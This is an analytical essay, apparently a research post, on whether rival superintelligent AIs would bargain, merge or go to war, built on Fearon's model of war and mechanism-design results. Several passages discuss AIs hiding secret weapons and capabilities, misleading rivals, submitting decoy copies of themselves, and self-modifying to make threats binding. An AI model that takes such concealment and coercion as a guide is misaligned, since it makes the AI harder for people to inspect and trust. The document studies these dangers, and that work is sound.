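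Excessive optimism on one side would not fully explain a war. Fearon pointed out that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds, so they can disagree only if some of their information is private. Each should also realise that its estimate leaves out what the other knows. They could avoid a war by sharing that information honestly, so an explanation of war has to show why they don't.

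Fearon's reason is that each side can gain by misleading the other. It may get a better settlement by exaggerating its strength, and it may lose a real advantage by revealing it. In his model, a statement that a side can make without sacrifice or risk does not change what the other side demands, except where the other side chooses at random between demands. If claiming to be ready for war brought a smaller demand, every type would do so, and the claim would carry no information.

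In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. Actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing than words, but they can also increase the danger of war. A highly resolved state may run a real risk of war to show its resolve, because a less resolved state would not take that risk.

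Hidden strength contributed to the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more than Russia did about the recently reformed Japanese army. Japan could not have convinced Russia just by announcing that its army was good. Fearon noted more generally that states may hide their capabilities to protect a successful first strike, and an AI with a secret weapon would have the same reason to hide it.

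Two sides can disagree about their chances even when both reason well. In the earlier example with hidden strengths between 0 and 1, the two strongest types each expect to win 75 per cent of the time, but when they meet, each has a 50 per cent chance. Each estimate is correct as an average over all the rivals the AI might have faced, but too high for this one. More intelligence cannot correct the estimate unless it also helps the AI discover its rival's strength.

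A simulated war has the same difficulty. The simulation has to include A's secret weapon to give the right result, so A must reveal it or trust whoever runs the simulation. Fighting over 1 per cent of the universe would also expose the weapon, so A might hold it back and lose. B could promise A a larger share if an inspection confirmed an advantage, but B would learn from A's request for an inspection that there was something to look for. The optimistic view is right if the AIs can prove what they have without weakening themselves, and if they can be held to the result.

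### Broken promises and incompatible demands

Fearon's two main causes of war between rational parties are private information and commitment problems. In a commitment problem, both sides prefer some bargain to war, but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

Suppose that A and B are dividing a resource that yields 1 unit a year for ten years. A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, but will have a 90 per cent chance next year. War destroys 20 per cent of what remains. If B fights now, it expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 units. If B waits, A can offer it at most the full 1 unit this year. From next year, A can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 units a year from war, so it will never leave B more than 0.28 units a year. Waiting therefore gives B at most 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52 units, so B attacks now, even though it knows everything that A knows.

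A merger could solve this problem by dividing all ten years at once. Each AI expects 4 units from a war today, so an even split of 5 each would satisfy both. But the merger would have to take effect before A became stronger, or bind A in some other way.

Commitments can also cause a war. Suppose A irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 60 per cent of the resource, and B, without knowing this, commits to fight unless it gets 50 per cent. Both commitments might be credible, and neither AI need have a secret weapon, but the two shares add up to 110 per cent.

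These examples fit the causes of conflict that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni identify in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities or better. Agents that maximise expected utility can end up in conflicts that all of them would rather avoid if they have private information and reasons not to disclose it, cannot make credible commitments, or fail to coordinate. Clifton and colleagues also consider AIs that do not regard conflict as a loss, including those that want to frustrate a rival's goals. Greater intelligence might help AIs disclose information and make credible commitments, but it would not by itself change their goals.

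### Estimating an AI's chance of victory

The amount of private information between two AIs would depend partly on how well each could estimate the other's strength. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argued that this would be unusually difficult in a war between AIs and people, using Fearon's model. Several of his reasons also apply to two AIs:

- AI developers measure capabilities with tests such as multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows how to turn a score into a chance of winning a war.
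- The fighting might take place mainly through computer networks, where there is little experience of large wars to learn from.
- Training produces strategies that no designer wrote down, so inspecting an AI may not reveal how it would act.
- AIs sometimes behave in unexpected ways when conditions differ from those of their training, as a first war between superintelligences surely would.

Other reasons for war between people and AIs apply less well to two AIs. Goldstein noted that people and AIs have different bodies, make decisions at different speeds and may analyse evidence differently. Two AIs with similar designs might be alike in all these ways and find each other easier to predict. Goldstein also expected people to be overconfident because many do not believe that AIs could become serious opponents. Another AI would have less reason to make that mistake.

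Goldstein himself raised the objection that two sides can find a war hard to predict and still agree about the odds. If neither AI has any idea who would win, both might put the chance at 50 per cent and divide the resource evenly, so their shared ignorance would help to keep the peace. The danger comes from tests that an AI runs on itself in secret. An AI that has tried out a new weapon this way knows something that its rival's best estimate leaves out, and the harder it is to judge AIs from the outside, the bigger this advantage is.

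## Checking what follows refusal or second thoughts

The calculations so far assume that refusal leads to a fixed outcome. In practice, B would have to decide whether to attack an AI that had merely declined an offer. If war would hurt B too, B might prefer to leave A alone. A would then choose between the merger and coexistence, and the shortfall of 1/6 would return.

### Whether B would attack

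Suppose A keeps the whole resource if the two coexist, and war would destroy both the resource and B's own energy and computing power. B gets nothing from the resource either way, so it would gain nothing by attacking and would lose its energy and computing power. This makes total destruction the hardest of B's threats to believe, even though it is the most frightening.

The threat of war is more credible when war would destroy less. Suppose each AI would win half the time, half of the resource would survive, and fighting would cost each AI 0.1 units of currency. B would expect b/4 − 0.1 from attacking, which is positive if b is above 0.4, so 60 per cent of B's types would attack. An A of type s would then expect 0.4s + 0.6 × (s/4 − 0.1), or 0.55s − 0.06, from refusing. This example easily passes Segal and Whinston's test, since the Kᵢ add up to about 0.91 and the test requires 0.67.

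An AI with more to lose is less likely to attack. If each AI controlled half of the resource, B would have b/2 under coexistence and would not give that up for b/4. But then the AIs would not need a threat, because an efficient voluntary merger is possible as long as neither controls more than about 79 per cent of the resource. The threat matters when one AI controls nearly everything, and the other AI, which has little to lose, has to make the threat.

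B might also attack for reasons other than punishing a refusal. It may want to fight before A becomes stronger, as in the earlier ten-year example, or to strike first because doing so gives it a large advantage. In these cases, refusal is especially likely to lead to war, even if nobody has threatened it.

A war might also stop before it destroys everything. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that the desire for peace undermines threats to fight. In a simplified version of their model, two AIs share 10 units equally, a battle destroys 2 units, and a surprise attack defeats the other side outright 40 per cent of the time. If the AIs would split the remaining units evenly after an inconclusive battle, a surprise attacker expects 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 units, compared with 5 from peace. The victim could try to deter the attack by threatening to fight on, but the threat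 would be hard to believe because, after the battle, both AIs would do better to divide the remaining 8 units than to destroy more of them.

According to Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without a total military victory. An AI that expects a war to end in a settlement has less to fear from refusing a merger, though a war between superintelligences might be over too quickly for a settlement.

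### How likely destruction has to be

A does not have to be certain that refusal would bring war. Let q be the probability of total destruction if A refuses, and suppose that A otherwise keeps the resource. An A of type s then expects (1 − q)s from refusing, and B gets nothing from the resource. These are the payoffs of a war that A is certain to win but that leaves only a share 1 − q of the resource. The earlier test for war with known odds therefore applies, with p = 1 and d = 1 − q:

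(1 − q)² ≤ 2/3.

So q must be at least 1 − √(2/3), or about 18 per cent.

The required probability is lower if A has more to lose. If war would also destroy other assets worth 5 units to A, a probability of about 3 per cent would be enough.

### Committing to attack

B could make its threat credible by giving up the choice of whether to carry it out. For example, it could build a device that has an 18 per cent chance of destroying the resource if A refuses. A would have to know about the device and believe that it works before deciding.

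B would also have to be unable to disarm the device, because once A had refused, both AIs would gain by agreeing to disarm it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev treat a threat as credible only if the parties would not later agree to replace it with something better for both, and a device that B could disarm would not meet that standard.

The device would never go off if it worked perfectly and every type of A joined. But some rivals might refuse whatever the risk, perhaps because they misjudged it. When a rival joins, the efficient merger is worth only 0.026 more than the best mechanism that lets A refuse in peace. When a rival refuses, the device has an 18 per cent chance of destroying a resource worth 0.5 on average. The threat therefore raises total value only if fewer than about 22 per cent of rivals would refuse regardless. This estimate leaves out false alarms and the possibility that B uses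 the same device to demand better terms.

At a probability of exactly 18 per cent, all types of both AIs join only if B transfers a lump sum of 1/6 to A on top of the AGV transfers. A then gets 1/2 on average, the same as under coexistence, and B gets the whole gain from the merger. About 58 per cent of A's types do worse than if B had left them alone. They agree because B has made refusing dangerous, as a shopkeeper might agree to pay for protection. Their agreement satisfies the participation constraint, but it is voluntary only in a weak sense.

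### Expectations about what follows a veto

Now suppose war would destroy the resource but cost B nothing else. B would get nothing whether it attacked or held back, so either response would be rational. Whether A joins then depends on which response A expects from B.

Zheng (2019) studied this kind of dependence in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for peace*. Two rivals can accept a mediator's division of a prize or fight for it. Peace is "implementable" if every type of rival would accept under at least one shared expectation about what would follow a veto. It is "securable" if every type would accept no matter which equilibrium of the conflict they expected to follow.

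In Zheng's model, war is a contest in which the side that makes the greater effort wins a prize worth 1. Whether it wins or not, a side of strength t that makes an effort of x gives up x/t, so a stronger side gives up less for the same effort. Each side knows only its own strength.

Suppose each side's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 4. The strongest type has the most to gain from a veto, especially if its rival mistakes it for the weakest. A side of strength 1 would never make an effort above 1, because that would use up more than the prize is worth, so a rival that thinks it faces such a side has no reason to exceed 1 either. The strongest type can then win for certain by using up 1/4 of the prize's value, which leaves it with 0.75. If the rival instead assumes it faces the strongest type, that type can expect only about 0.30, which is the probability that the rival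 gives up without a fight.

An even division therefore works if both sides expect a refuser's rival to assume the refuser is as strong as possible. But if each side's strongest type expects its rival to underestimate it, the two together need 1.5, more than the prize's value of 1. Zheng proved that when both sides' strengths have the same range, peace is securable only if the weakest type is at least half as strong as the strongest, whatever the probabilities within the range. Those probabilities do affect whether peace is implementable, which it always is when both strengths are uniform over the same range. If each side's strength is either 1 or 4, and the probability of 1 is more than two thirds, no expectation can guarantee peace.

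A small chance that an AI is unusually weak can stop peace from being securable. Peace is securable if strengths range from 3 to 4, but not if each side also has a tiny chance of a strength near 1.5, because a strong side can then hope that its rival will mistake it for a weak one. In the earlier example of a hidden first strike, a small chance that an AI was unusually strong also removed the guarantee of peace.

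*An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (Ding, 2026) gives a simpler proof of which beliefs about a refuser help the refuser most and least. The result holds for any distribution of strengths, including one with gaps.

It also matters who proposes the deal. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2026) replaces the mediator with one of the rivals. If that rival offers to pay the other to withdraw, peace can be implementable but never securable, because the proposer may always hope that a smaller offer will be accepted. If it instead asks to be paid to withdraw, peace can be securable, but only if it asks for the lowest value that the other side might place on the prize.

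If war would destroy everything however hard each AI fought, A would not need to guess how hard B would fight, but it would still have to guess whether B would attack. If A could reasonably put the chance of an attack below 18 per cent, the efficient merger would be implementable but not secure.

### What a refusal reveals

When one party refuses a deal that everyone was expected to accept, the others have to work out why. Cramton and Palfrey suggest they look for a "credible veto set". This is a set of types that would all gain by refusing if the others concluded that the refuser belonged to it, while every other type would still prefer the deal. If such sets exist and each contains a type that strictly gains, the mechanism is not "ratifiable".

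In one of their examples, two firms that each know only their own production costs consider forming a cartel. If a refusal revealed nothing, both would join whatever their costs. But firms with low costs gain least from the cartel, so a refusal suggests that the refuser's costs are low. The rival then expects the refuser to produce a lot and cuts its own output. This makes refusing worthwhile for firms in about the lowest 44 per cent of the range of costs, and the cartel fails.

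Refusing can also hurt the party that refuses. Suppose a buyer and a seller can go to arbitration if they fail to agree, but only if both are willing to pay for it. A seller who refuses a deal appears to value the object highly. The buyer then expects to gain less from arbitration and is less likely to pay for it. This makes refusing worse for the seller, so more mechanisms satisfy the participation constraint.

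Either effect could arise between AIs. With a lump sum of 1/6, A prefers coexistence to the merger if its value is above 0.42. Suppose B would attack if it did not know A's value, but not if it believed the value was above 0.42, because such an A would fight harder. Refusing would then lead to coexistence, so only types of A above 0.42 would refuse. B would be right to infer from a refusal that A's value was above 0.42, and the merger would fail even though B had meant its threat. If B instead took a refusal as a sign that A was preparing to attack, B might strike sooner, and A would have more reason to join.

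When a mechanism is not ratifiable, its outcome can sometimes still be reached another way. *Ratification and veto constraints in mechanism design* gives examples in which a different mechanism produces the same outcome and still lets each party veto.

Accepting a proposal can also reveal weakness. In *Unequal Peace*, Kamranzadeh and Zheng (2025) consider a mediator who cares equally about two contestants whose strengths are drawn from the same distribution. The best proposal still offers one of them much more than the other. The favoured contestant always accepts, so accepting does not make it look weak. The other accepts only occasionally. An AI might worry that agreeing to merge would make it look weak if its rival then refused.

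### When one of several AIs refuses

Cramton and Palfrey assume that a single veto cancels the deal for everyone. But with three or more AIs, the others might merge without the one that refused. If they could also seize its assets with little loss to themselves, it would end up with nothing, as it would after a war that destroyed everything. This threat would be far more credible than mutual destruction because the others would gain by carrying it out. They might even prefer that the AI refuse, or they might never invite it to join.

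However, seizing the assets may not be worth a war. Suppose three AIs each control a third of all resources, and two of them merge and attack the third. If the chance of victory equals the share of resources, the pair wins two thirds of the time. It already holds two thirds of the resources, so it ends up with less on average if war destroys anything. If the odds instead depend on the squares of the resources, the pair wins 80 per cent of the time and gains on average if war destroys less than a sixth of the total.

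Separate AIs might each leave the fighting to the others, but a merged successor would not have that problem. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes another advantage a group has over a lone refuser. Its members can share private information with each other while hiding it from the refuser, so they can coordinate a punishment the refuser cannot fully anticipate.

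### Second thoughts after joining

Even if every AI joins, one may regret it when it sees the result. Suppose that A values the resource at 0.9 and B values it at 0.95. Under AGV without a lump sum, A gives up the resource and receives

(0.95² − 0.9²)/2 ≈ 0.05.

Before A knew B's value, it expected about 0.57 from the merger. In an even war that destroyed half the resource, A would expect 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. A therefore fights if it still can.

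When this kind of war is the alternative, the AI that doesn't get the resource would rather fight in about 34 per cent of cases, even though every type joined the merger willingly. If A could take the resource back without a fight, it would want to in about 85 per cent of cases.

A different set of payments can remove the temptation to fight. Under the rule described earlier for two AIs that each control half, the AI with the higher report gets the whole resource and pays the other a third of its own report. A would then receive about 0.32 instead of 0.05. The AI that gives up the resource always receives at least a third of what the resource is worth to it, compared with a quarter from an even war that destroys half. The other AI also does better than in a war. Honesty is best even if an AI can lie and then fight when it dislikes the result. With even odds, the rule works if war destroys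 at least a third of the resource. The rule would not stop A from keeping the resource if B were unwilling to fight.

This rule works because both AIs know the odds. *Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay, 2009) studies countries that have private information about war and can fight after seeing any offer. An arrangement is "war consistent" if a country always prefers the offer to war, given what the offer reveals about its rival. In one version of the model, each country privately knows what it expects to get from war. All pairs of war payoffs that add up to less than the whole prize are equally likely, so a peaceful division could always leave both countries better off.

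Fey and Ramsay proved that no war-consistent arrangement can always keep the peace in this case. A country can exaggerate what it would get from war in the hope of a larger share. If the two countries' claims are incompatible, it can fight and get what it would have expected from war anyway. To make honesty worthwhile, settlements would have to average at least 4/3 of the prize. Letting a third party withhold some of the prize does not help.

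Peace becomes possible if neither country can fight after agreeing to take part. In Fey and Ramsay's solution, each country gets the payoff it claims if the two claims add up to less than 1. Otherwise each is penalized and gets its claim minus 1. Suppose a country expects 0.4 from war but claims 0.6. It gets 0.6 two thirds of the time and −0.4 the rest, averaging about 0.27, while honesty would give it 0.4. If it could fight instead of accepting the penalty, lying would give it about 0.53 on average.

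Compte and Jehiel (2009), in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, found a similar limit for parties dividing something of known size. If each party has a private alternative it can always fall back on, and nobody provides a subsidy, some inefficiency is inevitable however their information is correlated. This makes McAfee and Reny's bets for correlated values less useful, since an AI with such an alternative could walk away from a bet it had lost.

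### Mediators that cannot enforce a deal

A mediator who can't enforce a settlement can sometimes make up for it by controlling what each side learns. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares a mediator, who can only make suggestions, with an arbitrator, who can impose a settlement.

Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and war destroys 30 per cent of a prize worth 1. A strong side always beats a weak one, and two equal sides have even odds. A strong side expects 0.7 from fighting a weak one and 0.35 from fighting another strong one. That averages 0.525, so an even division, worth 0.5, would not satisfy it.

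The best arbitrator gives a strong side 0.625 of the prize if its rival is weak, and divides the prize evenly if both sides are weak. If both claim to be strong, the arbitrator divides it evenly half the time and lets them fight the other half, so that weak sides have no reason to lie. War breaks out in 12.5 per cent of cases.

A strong side will reject 0.625 if the offer reveals that its rival is weak, because it could get 0.7 by fighting. When the rival is weak, the mediator therefore offers the strong side 0.7 five eighths of the time and 0.5 otherwise. A strong side offered 0.5 cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong, and it would get exactly 0.5 on average from war, so it accepts. Its average payoff against a weak side is still 0.625, and the chance of war is still 12.5 per cent. Hörner and colleagues proved that a mediator can always match an arbitrator in their model. If the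 two sides told each other their strengths directly, the best honest arrangement in this example would lead to war 20 per cent of the time.

The mediator has to keep the reports secret and be willing to walk away when both sides claim to be strong, even though this leads to war. Hörner and colleagues suggest that a mediator who cannot commit to walking away may do no better than direct talks. For two AIs, the mediator might be a program that both had inspected.

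Secrecy would be less useful for deciding who gets a resource. Suppose the successor hid B's value and told A only that it had to give up the resource. If A's own value were 0.9, A would know that B's was between 0.9 and 1. A could then expect a payment of about 0.05 under AGV, but it would still rather fight.

### Handing over control first

The AIs could prevent second thoughts by making the handover irrevocable before anyone knows the result. They would submit sealed reports, transfer the resource and their weapons to the successor, and only then let it open the reports. An A with a value of 0.9 would agree because it expects 0.57 on average. If it then learned that B's value was 0.95, it couldn't fight because it would have already given up its weapons.

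This restores the interim participation constraint, so war must again be at least as destructive as the earlier thresholds require. The AIs would still have to decide how to make the transfer. If one goes first, the other can attack it, so they might proceed in small steps. But each step can change the balance of power. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, a side can use what it gains from an agreement to fight for more. The AIs would have to design the steps so that neither ever gained by stopping partway.

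A handover also covers only the assets the AIs know about. An AI with a hidden weapon could join, wait for the result and, if it lost, attack the successor. It might prefer this to refusing, so the merger could be unsafe even if every AI joined.

### Disclosing information on conditions

The AIs might instead solve the problem by revealing the private information that causes it, but an AI that can prove something may still choose not to reveal it. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without this information, its rival would not risk attacking either place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The country therefore refuses the inspection, and war can follow.

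Conditional disclosure solves this problem in theory. Each AI submits a program that can read the other AI's program. The program reveals its AI's private information only if the other program will do the same and then carry out the agreed plan. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other AI. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could expect if the others punished it. The outcome can be fully efficient, and the parties need no payments to keep them honest.

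In the running example, the AIs would then not need the threat of war. If A proved its value was 0.9 and B proved its value was 0.95, B could buy the resource for 0.925, and each would gain 0.025. For any pair of values, both AIs could do at least as well as under coexistence, so the right to refuse would do no harm.

The programs need a way to check each other without getting stuck in a loop. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves avoid the loop, but they reject other programs that behave in the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program usually simulates its rival and cooperates if the rival would. With a small probability, it cooperates without running the full simulation, which eventually ends the chain of programs simulating each other. This makes the program slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1 per cent, a cheating program can gain at most about 2 per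 cent of the largest payoff in the game.

It is much harder to prove that the program an AI shows its rival is the one controlling the AI's actions. An AI could submit a harmless copy of itself while another version controlled its weapons. It could give its rival direct access to the computers it runs on, but the rival would still have to rule out that it was also running on others. A company that hosted both AIs could vouch for them, but there might be no outsider they both trust.

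Inspecting an AI's code may also reveal information that the AI wants to withhold. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both AIs in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but report only what the programs have agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. This protects secrets but does not prove that the copies are genuine. DiGiovanni and Clifton also note that separately trained neural networks may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

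With an irrevocable handover, the AIs don't need to understand each other's minds as well, since they mainly need to check the successor and account for each other's assets. But their values stay private, so they still need a threat or a suitable division of ownership to make an efficient merger acceptable. Conditional disclosure removes that need, but only if each AI can verify what controls the other's behaviour.

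How much an undetected deception matters depends on what would follow refusal. Suppose each AI suspects the other has secretly kept enough power to take everything after the handover. If refusing means an evenly matched war that destroys half the resource, every type still joins under AGV as long as it puts the chance of such a trap below about 57 per cent. If refusing brings only the minimum 18 per cent chance of destruction, A's critical type has no margin, so any suspicion makes it refuse. If refusing means certain destruction, an AI loses nothing by joining, even if it is almost sure the merger is a trap.

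## Choosing among terms that everyone would accept

An AI that faces certain destruction if it refuses will accept a merger on almost any terms. The threat gets every type to join, but it doesn't determine which of the many possible mergers they join. In the running example, either AI could pay the other a lump sum of up to 1/6 on top of the AGV transfers, and every type would still join.

Many inefficient deals would be acceptable too. The AIs could split the resource in half, or A could take all of it and offer to sell it to B at a price A chooses. A's best price is halfway between its own value, s, and 1, so it asks for 0.65 if s is 0.3. Every type of B would accept this arrangement, because B can decline to buy and be no worse off than after a war.

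| Terms | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient merger, B pays A 1/6 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Efficient merger, no lump sum | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Efficient merger, A pays B 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Equal division | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| A takes the resource and names a price | 0.583 | 0.042 | 0.625 |
| B takes the resource and names a price | 0.042 | 0.583 | 0.625 |

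The threat of destruction makes an efficient merger possible, but an AI that could dictate the terms would not choose one. To keep B honest in an efficient merger, A has to leave it at least 1/6 on average, so A gets at most 1/2. If A names a price instead, it misses some worthwhile transfers but gets 0.583. If war would also destroy B's energy or computing power, A could demand some of that as well.

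### Deals that both AIs would want to change

If A dictates the price, it may be hard for A to stick to it. Suppose s is 0.3, b is 0.5 and A asks for 0.65. B declines, so A learns that b is below 0.65, and both would now gain from a lower price, such as 0.4. But if B expects a second offer, it may decline the first even when b is 0.7, and A then loses the advantage of naming the price. To keep that advantage, A has to make sure that neither AI can reopen the deal.

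Holmstrom and Myerson's example of a rule that the parties might unanimously reject raises the same problem. They call a rule durable if it can withstand such a rejection, and they proved that efficient durable rules exist. An efficient merger has a defence against unanimous rejection because it already creates the largest possible total for every pair of values, so no change can leave both AIs better off. This is true of every efficient merger in the table, so it does not help the AIs choose a lump sum.

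Haggling over the lump sum can also make AGV's payments incorrect, because they depend on what each AI believes about the other. If war would destroy only the resource, an A that values it at 1 would lose 2/3 if the talks failed, while an A that values it at 0 would lose only 1/6. The AIs that care least about the resource can therefore hold out longest, so when A holds out, B has reason to think that s is low.

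### A game of two demands

Each AI might instead commit to a demand and leave its rival to choose between yielding and war. In a simple version, two AIs dispute a prize worth 1, and each demands either 0.6 or 0.4 without seeing the other's choice. If one demands 0.6 and the other 0.4, both get what they asked for. If both demand 0.4, they split the prize evenly. If both demand 0.6, they go to war and each ends up with −D, where D is the value of what it loses besides the prize.

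Let h be the probability that the rival demands 0.6. A high demand is then worth 0.6(1 − h) − Dh, and a low one is worth 0.5(1 − h) + 0.4h. In the symmetric equilibrium, each AI chooses at random and the two demands are worth the same, so

h = 0.1/(0.5 + D).

War happens when both demand 0.6, which has probability h².

| Loss from war, D | Chance that an AI demands 0.6 | Chance of war | Average loss to the two AIs together |
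|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 0.040 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.16% | 0.008 |
| 9.5 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.002 |

When war would be more destructive in this equilibrium, it is so much rarer that the average loss falls. This is the best argument that the threat of mutual destruction is safe.

However, if war would be terrible, each AI can also demand more, because its rival would accept a smaller share to avoid fighting. If the AIs choose between demanding 0.9 and 0.1 instead, h is 0.4/(0.5 + D). With D at 9.5, the chance of war is 0.16 per cent, 16 times as high as with the smaller demands.

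The game also has two equilibria in which one AI always demands 0.6 and the other always yields. Neither leads to war, but each AI prefers the one in which it makes the demand. If each expects the equilibrium it prefers, both demand 0.6 and war is certain, however bad war would be. A higher D makes this mistake less likely, because an AI needs more confidence before it will demand 0.6. At D = 0 it must be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will yield, and at D = 9.5 more than 99 per cent sure. An AI that is 99.5 per cent sure will still demand 0.6, and the game does not guarantee that it is right.

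Sometimes an AI can back down from a demand but loses something by doing so. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes an earlier model by Crawford in which only the party itself knows how much it would lose. Disagreement can occur in this model, and if large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of it. Being able to back down does not remove that risk, perhaps because it also makes a bold demand less risky to try.

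### Raising the risk of war

An AI that would never start a ruinous war can still take steps that might lead to one by accident. Scholars of nuclear strategy call this brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of war, hoping the other will give in first.

Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, studied crises of this kind without assuming a particular bargaining procedure. In one of their examples, a challenger tries to take something worth 1 from a defender. War gives the challenger a payoff of −1 and the defender a payoff of either −2 or −1, with equal chances, and only the defender knows which. The defender can respond cautiously, getting 0.4 of the asset with a 5 per cent risk of war, or boldly, getting 0.75 with a 20 per cent risk.

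A defender with a war payoff of −2 expects 0.05 × (−2) + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.28 from caution and 0.2 from boldness, so it is cautious. A defender with a war payoff of −1 expects 0.33 from caution and 0.4 from boldness, so it is bold. The challenger expects 0.52 against the first defender and 0 against the second, so a challenge is worthwhile. War happens 12.5 per cent of the time, even though it is worse for both sides than any division of the asset.

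Kenkel and Schram proved that in all such contests, a more resolved party runs at least as much risk of war as a less resolved one and expects at least as high a payoff. This is because either type could imitate the other. Here, war hurts the more resolved defender less, by 1. If it copied the less resolved defender's cautious strategy, it would face the same 0.05 risk of war and do better by 0.05 × 1, so its advantage must be at least 0.05. The less resolved defender could copy the bold strategy, which carries a 0.20 risk of war, so the advantage can be at most 0.20. The actual advantage is 0.12. In general, the two limits are consistent only if the more resolved type runs at least as much risk.

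Because resolve is rewarded, AIs have a reason to run risks even when neither wants war. Making war worse would not necessarily solve this. If every war payoff in the example were 8 lower, both types of defender would be cautious and the challenger would still challenge. The chance of war would fall to 5 per cent, but the two sides' average combined loss would rise from 0.4 to about 0.98. This is the opposite of the demand game, where an AI can make the risk as small as it likes. Here even the cautious response carries a 5 per cent risk.

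The link between resolve and risk can also reverse if resolved parties are better at limited conflict. In another of Kenkel and Schram's examples, moving from a mild measure to a strong one adds 0.05 to the burden on a less resolved defender and 0.3 to the burden on a more resolved one, so the less resolved defender takes the riskier measure. An AI that would do well in an all-out war might likewise have easy ways to disrupt a rival's computers without much danger of escalation.

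*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* finds, however, that when each state is uncertain of the other's resolve, greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail and lower its expected payoff. Reducing misperception can also make a crisis less stable. Kenkel and Schram compare two types that face a rival whose beliefs are the same in both cases. If a change in resolve also changes what the rival believes or does, greater resolve may not help.

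Brinkmanship also may not work well. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models a proposer and a vetoer who bargain repeatedly without end. In the model, proposers who are more inclined to take risks engage in brinkmanship and are likely to fail. This result may be less reassuring for a merger, which two AIs would negotiate only once.

Schwarz and Sonin's *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments* models a potential aggressor that demands concessions by threatening war when neither side can commit itself. In the model, a continuous stream of payments appeases the aggressor better than a lump sum, because after a lump sum the aggressor would be free to threaten again. Two AIs that agree on a lump sum would therefore want the payment and the handover to happen at the same time.

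### Racing to commit

In the demand game, the AIs choose at the same time. If A could commit to 0.6 and show B the commitment before B chose, B would yield. Each AI therefore wants to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that this could push AIs to commit while they still understand little about each other. The advantage depends on the order in which the AIs learn of each other's commitments, which may differ from the order in which they make them. An AI that has not yet learned what its rival will do can still ignore the rival's threats.

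AIs that only want to resist bullying could have the same trouble. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish any rival that makes unfair demands. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, they discover the difference and go to war.

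The two standards can recommend very different divisions. Suppose that A always wants more of a resource, while B can achieve everything it wants with half. If disagreement is worth zero to both, the Nash solution gives each AI half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds, so that each AI achieves two thirds of its best possible result. If A insists on two thirds and B insists on half, their demands add up to more than the whole. Making war equally worse for both changes neither division, so it does not bring the demands any closer.

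*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even superintelligences may fail to avoid this, because they may have to commit before they are wise enough to choose well, since waiting lets others commit first. People make devastating commitments less often, but they cannot rewrite their own minds, and they usually have a reputation to protect among many others. The argument is speculative, and any AI able to win such a war might also be able to avoid the race.

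DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that two AIs may lock in incompatible demands if each needs time to verify what the other has done. Each could promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one, but a rival that knew of this promise could safely demand more. An AI might therefore prefer to commit without such an exit.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* took a more optimistic view of artificial superintelligence (ASI). It originally argued that an AI could escape a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought that if both AIs entered the race with nearly compatible demands, the proposal might stop the small overlap from escalating to disaster.

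The AIs' developers might be better placed to prevent the problem. Torges (2021) argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that aligning each AI with its developer's wishes would not be enough, and that developers could not safely leave the matter to the AIs. Developers could build separate systems designed to avoid costly conflict, or a single joint system. Building a joint system would amount to merging before there were any rival AIs. Torges thought the joint system would be better for the world but that developers had at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones.

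### Programs that renegotiate

AIs might also agree on how to limit the damage if their demands clash, even if they can't agree on the demands. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off and some better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, two AIs could make their usual demands but, if those clash, accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

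*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) explores when each party would choose such a change for itself. As in conditional disclosure, each party submits a program that can read the other's. In the paper's main example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for two people to meet. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

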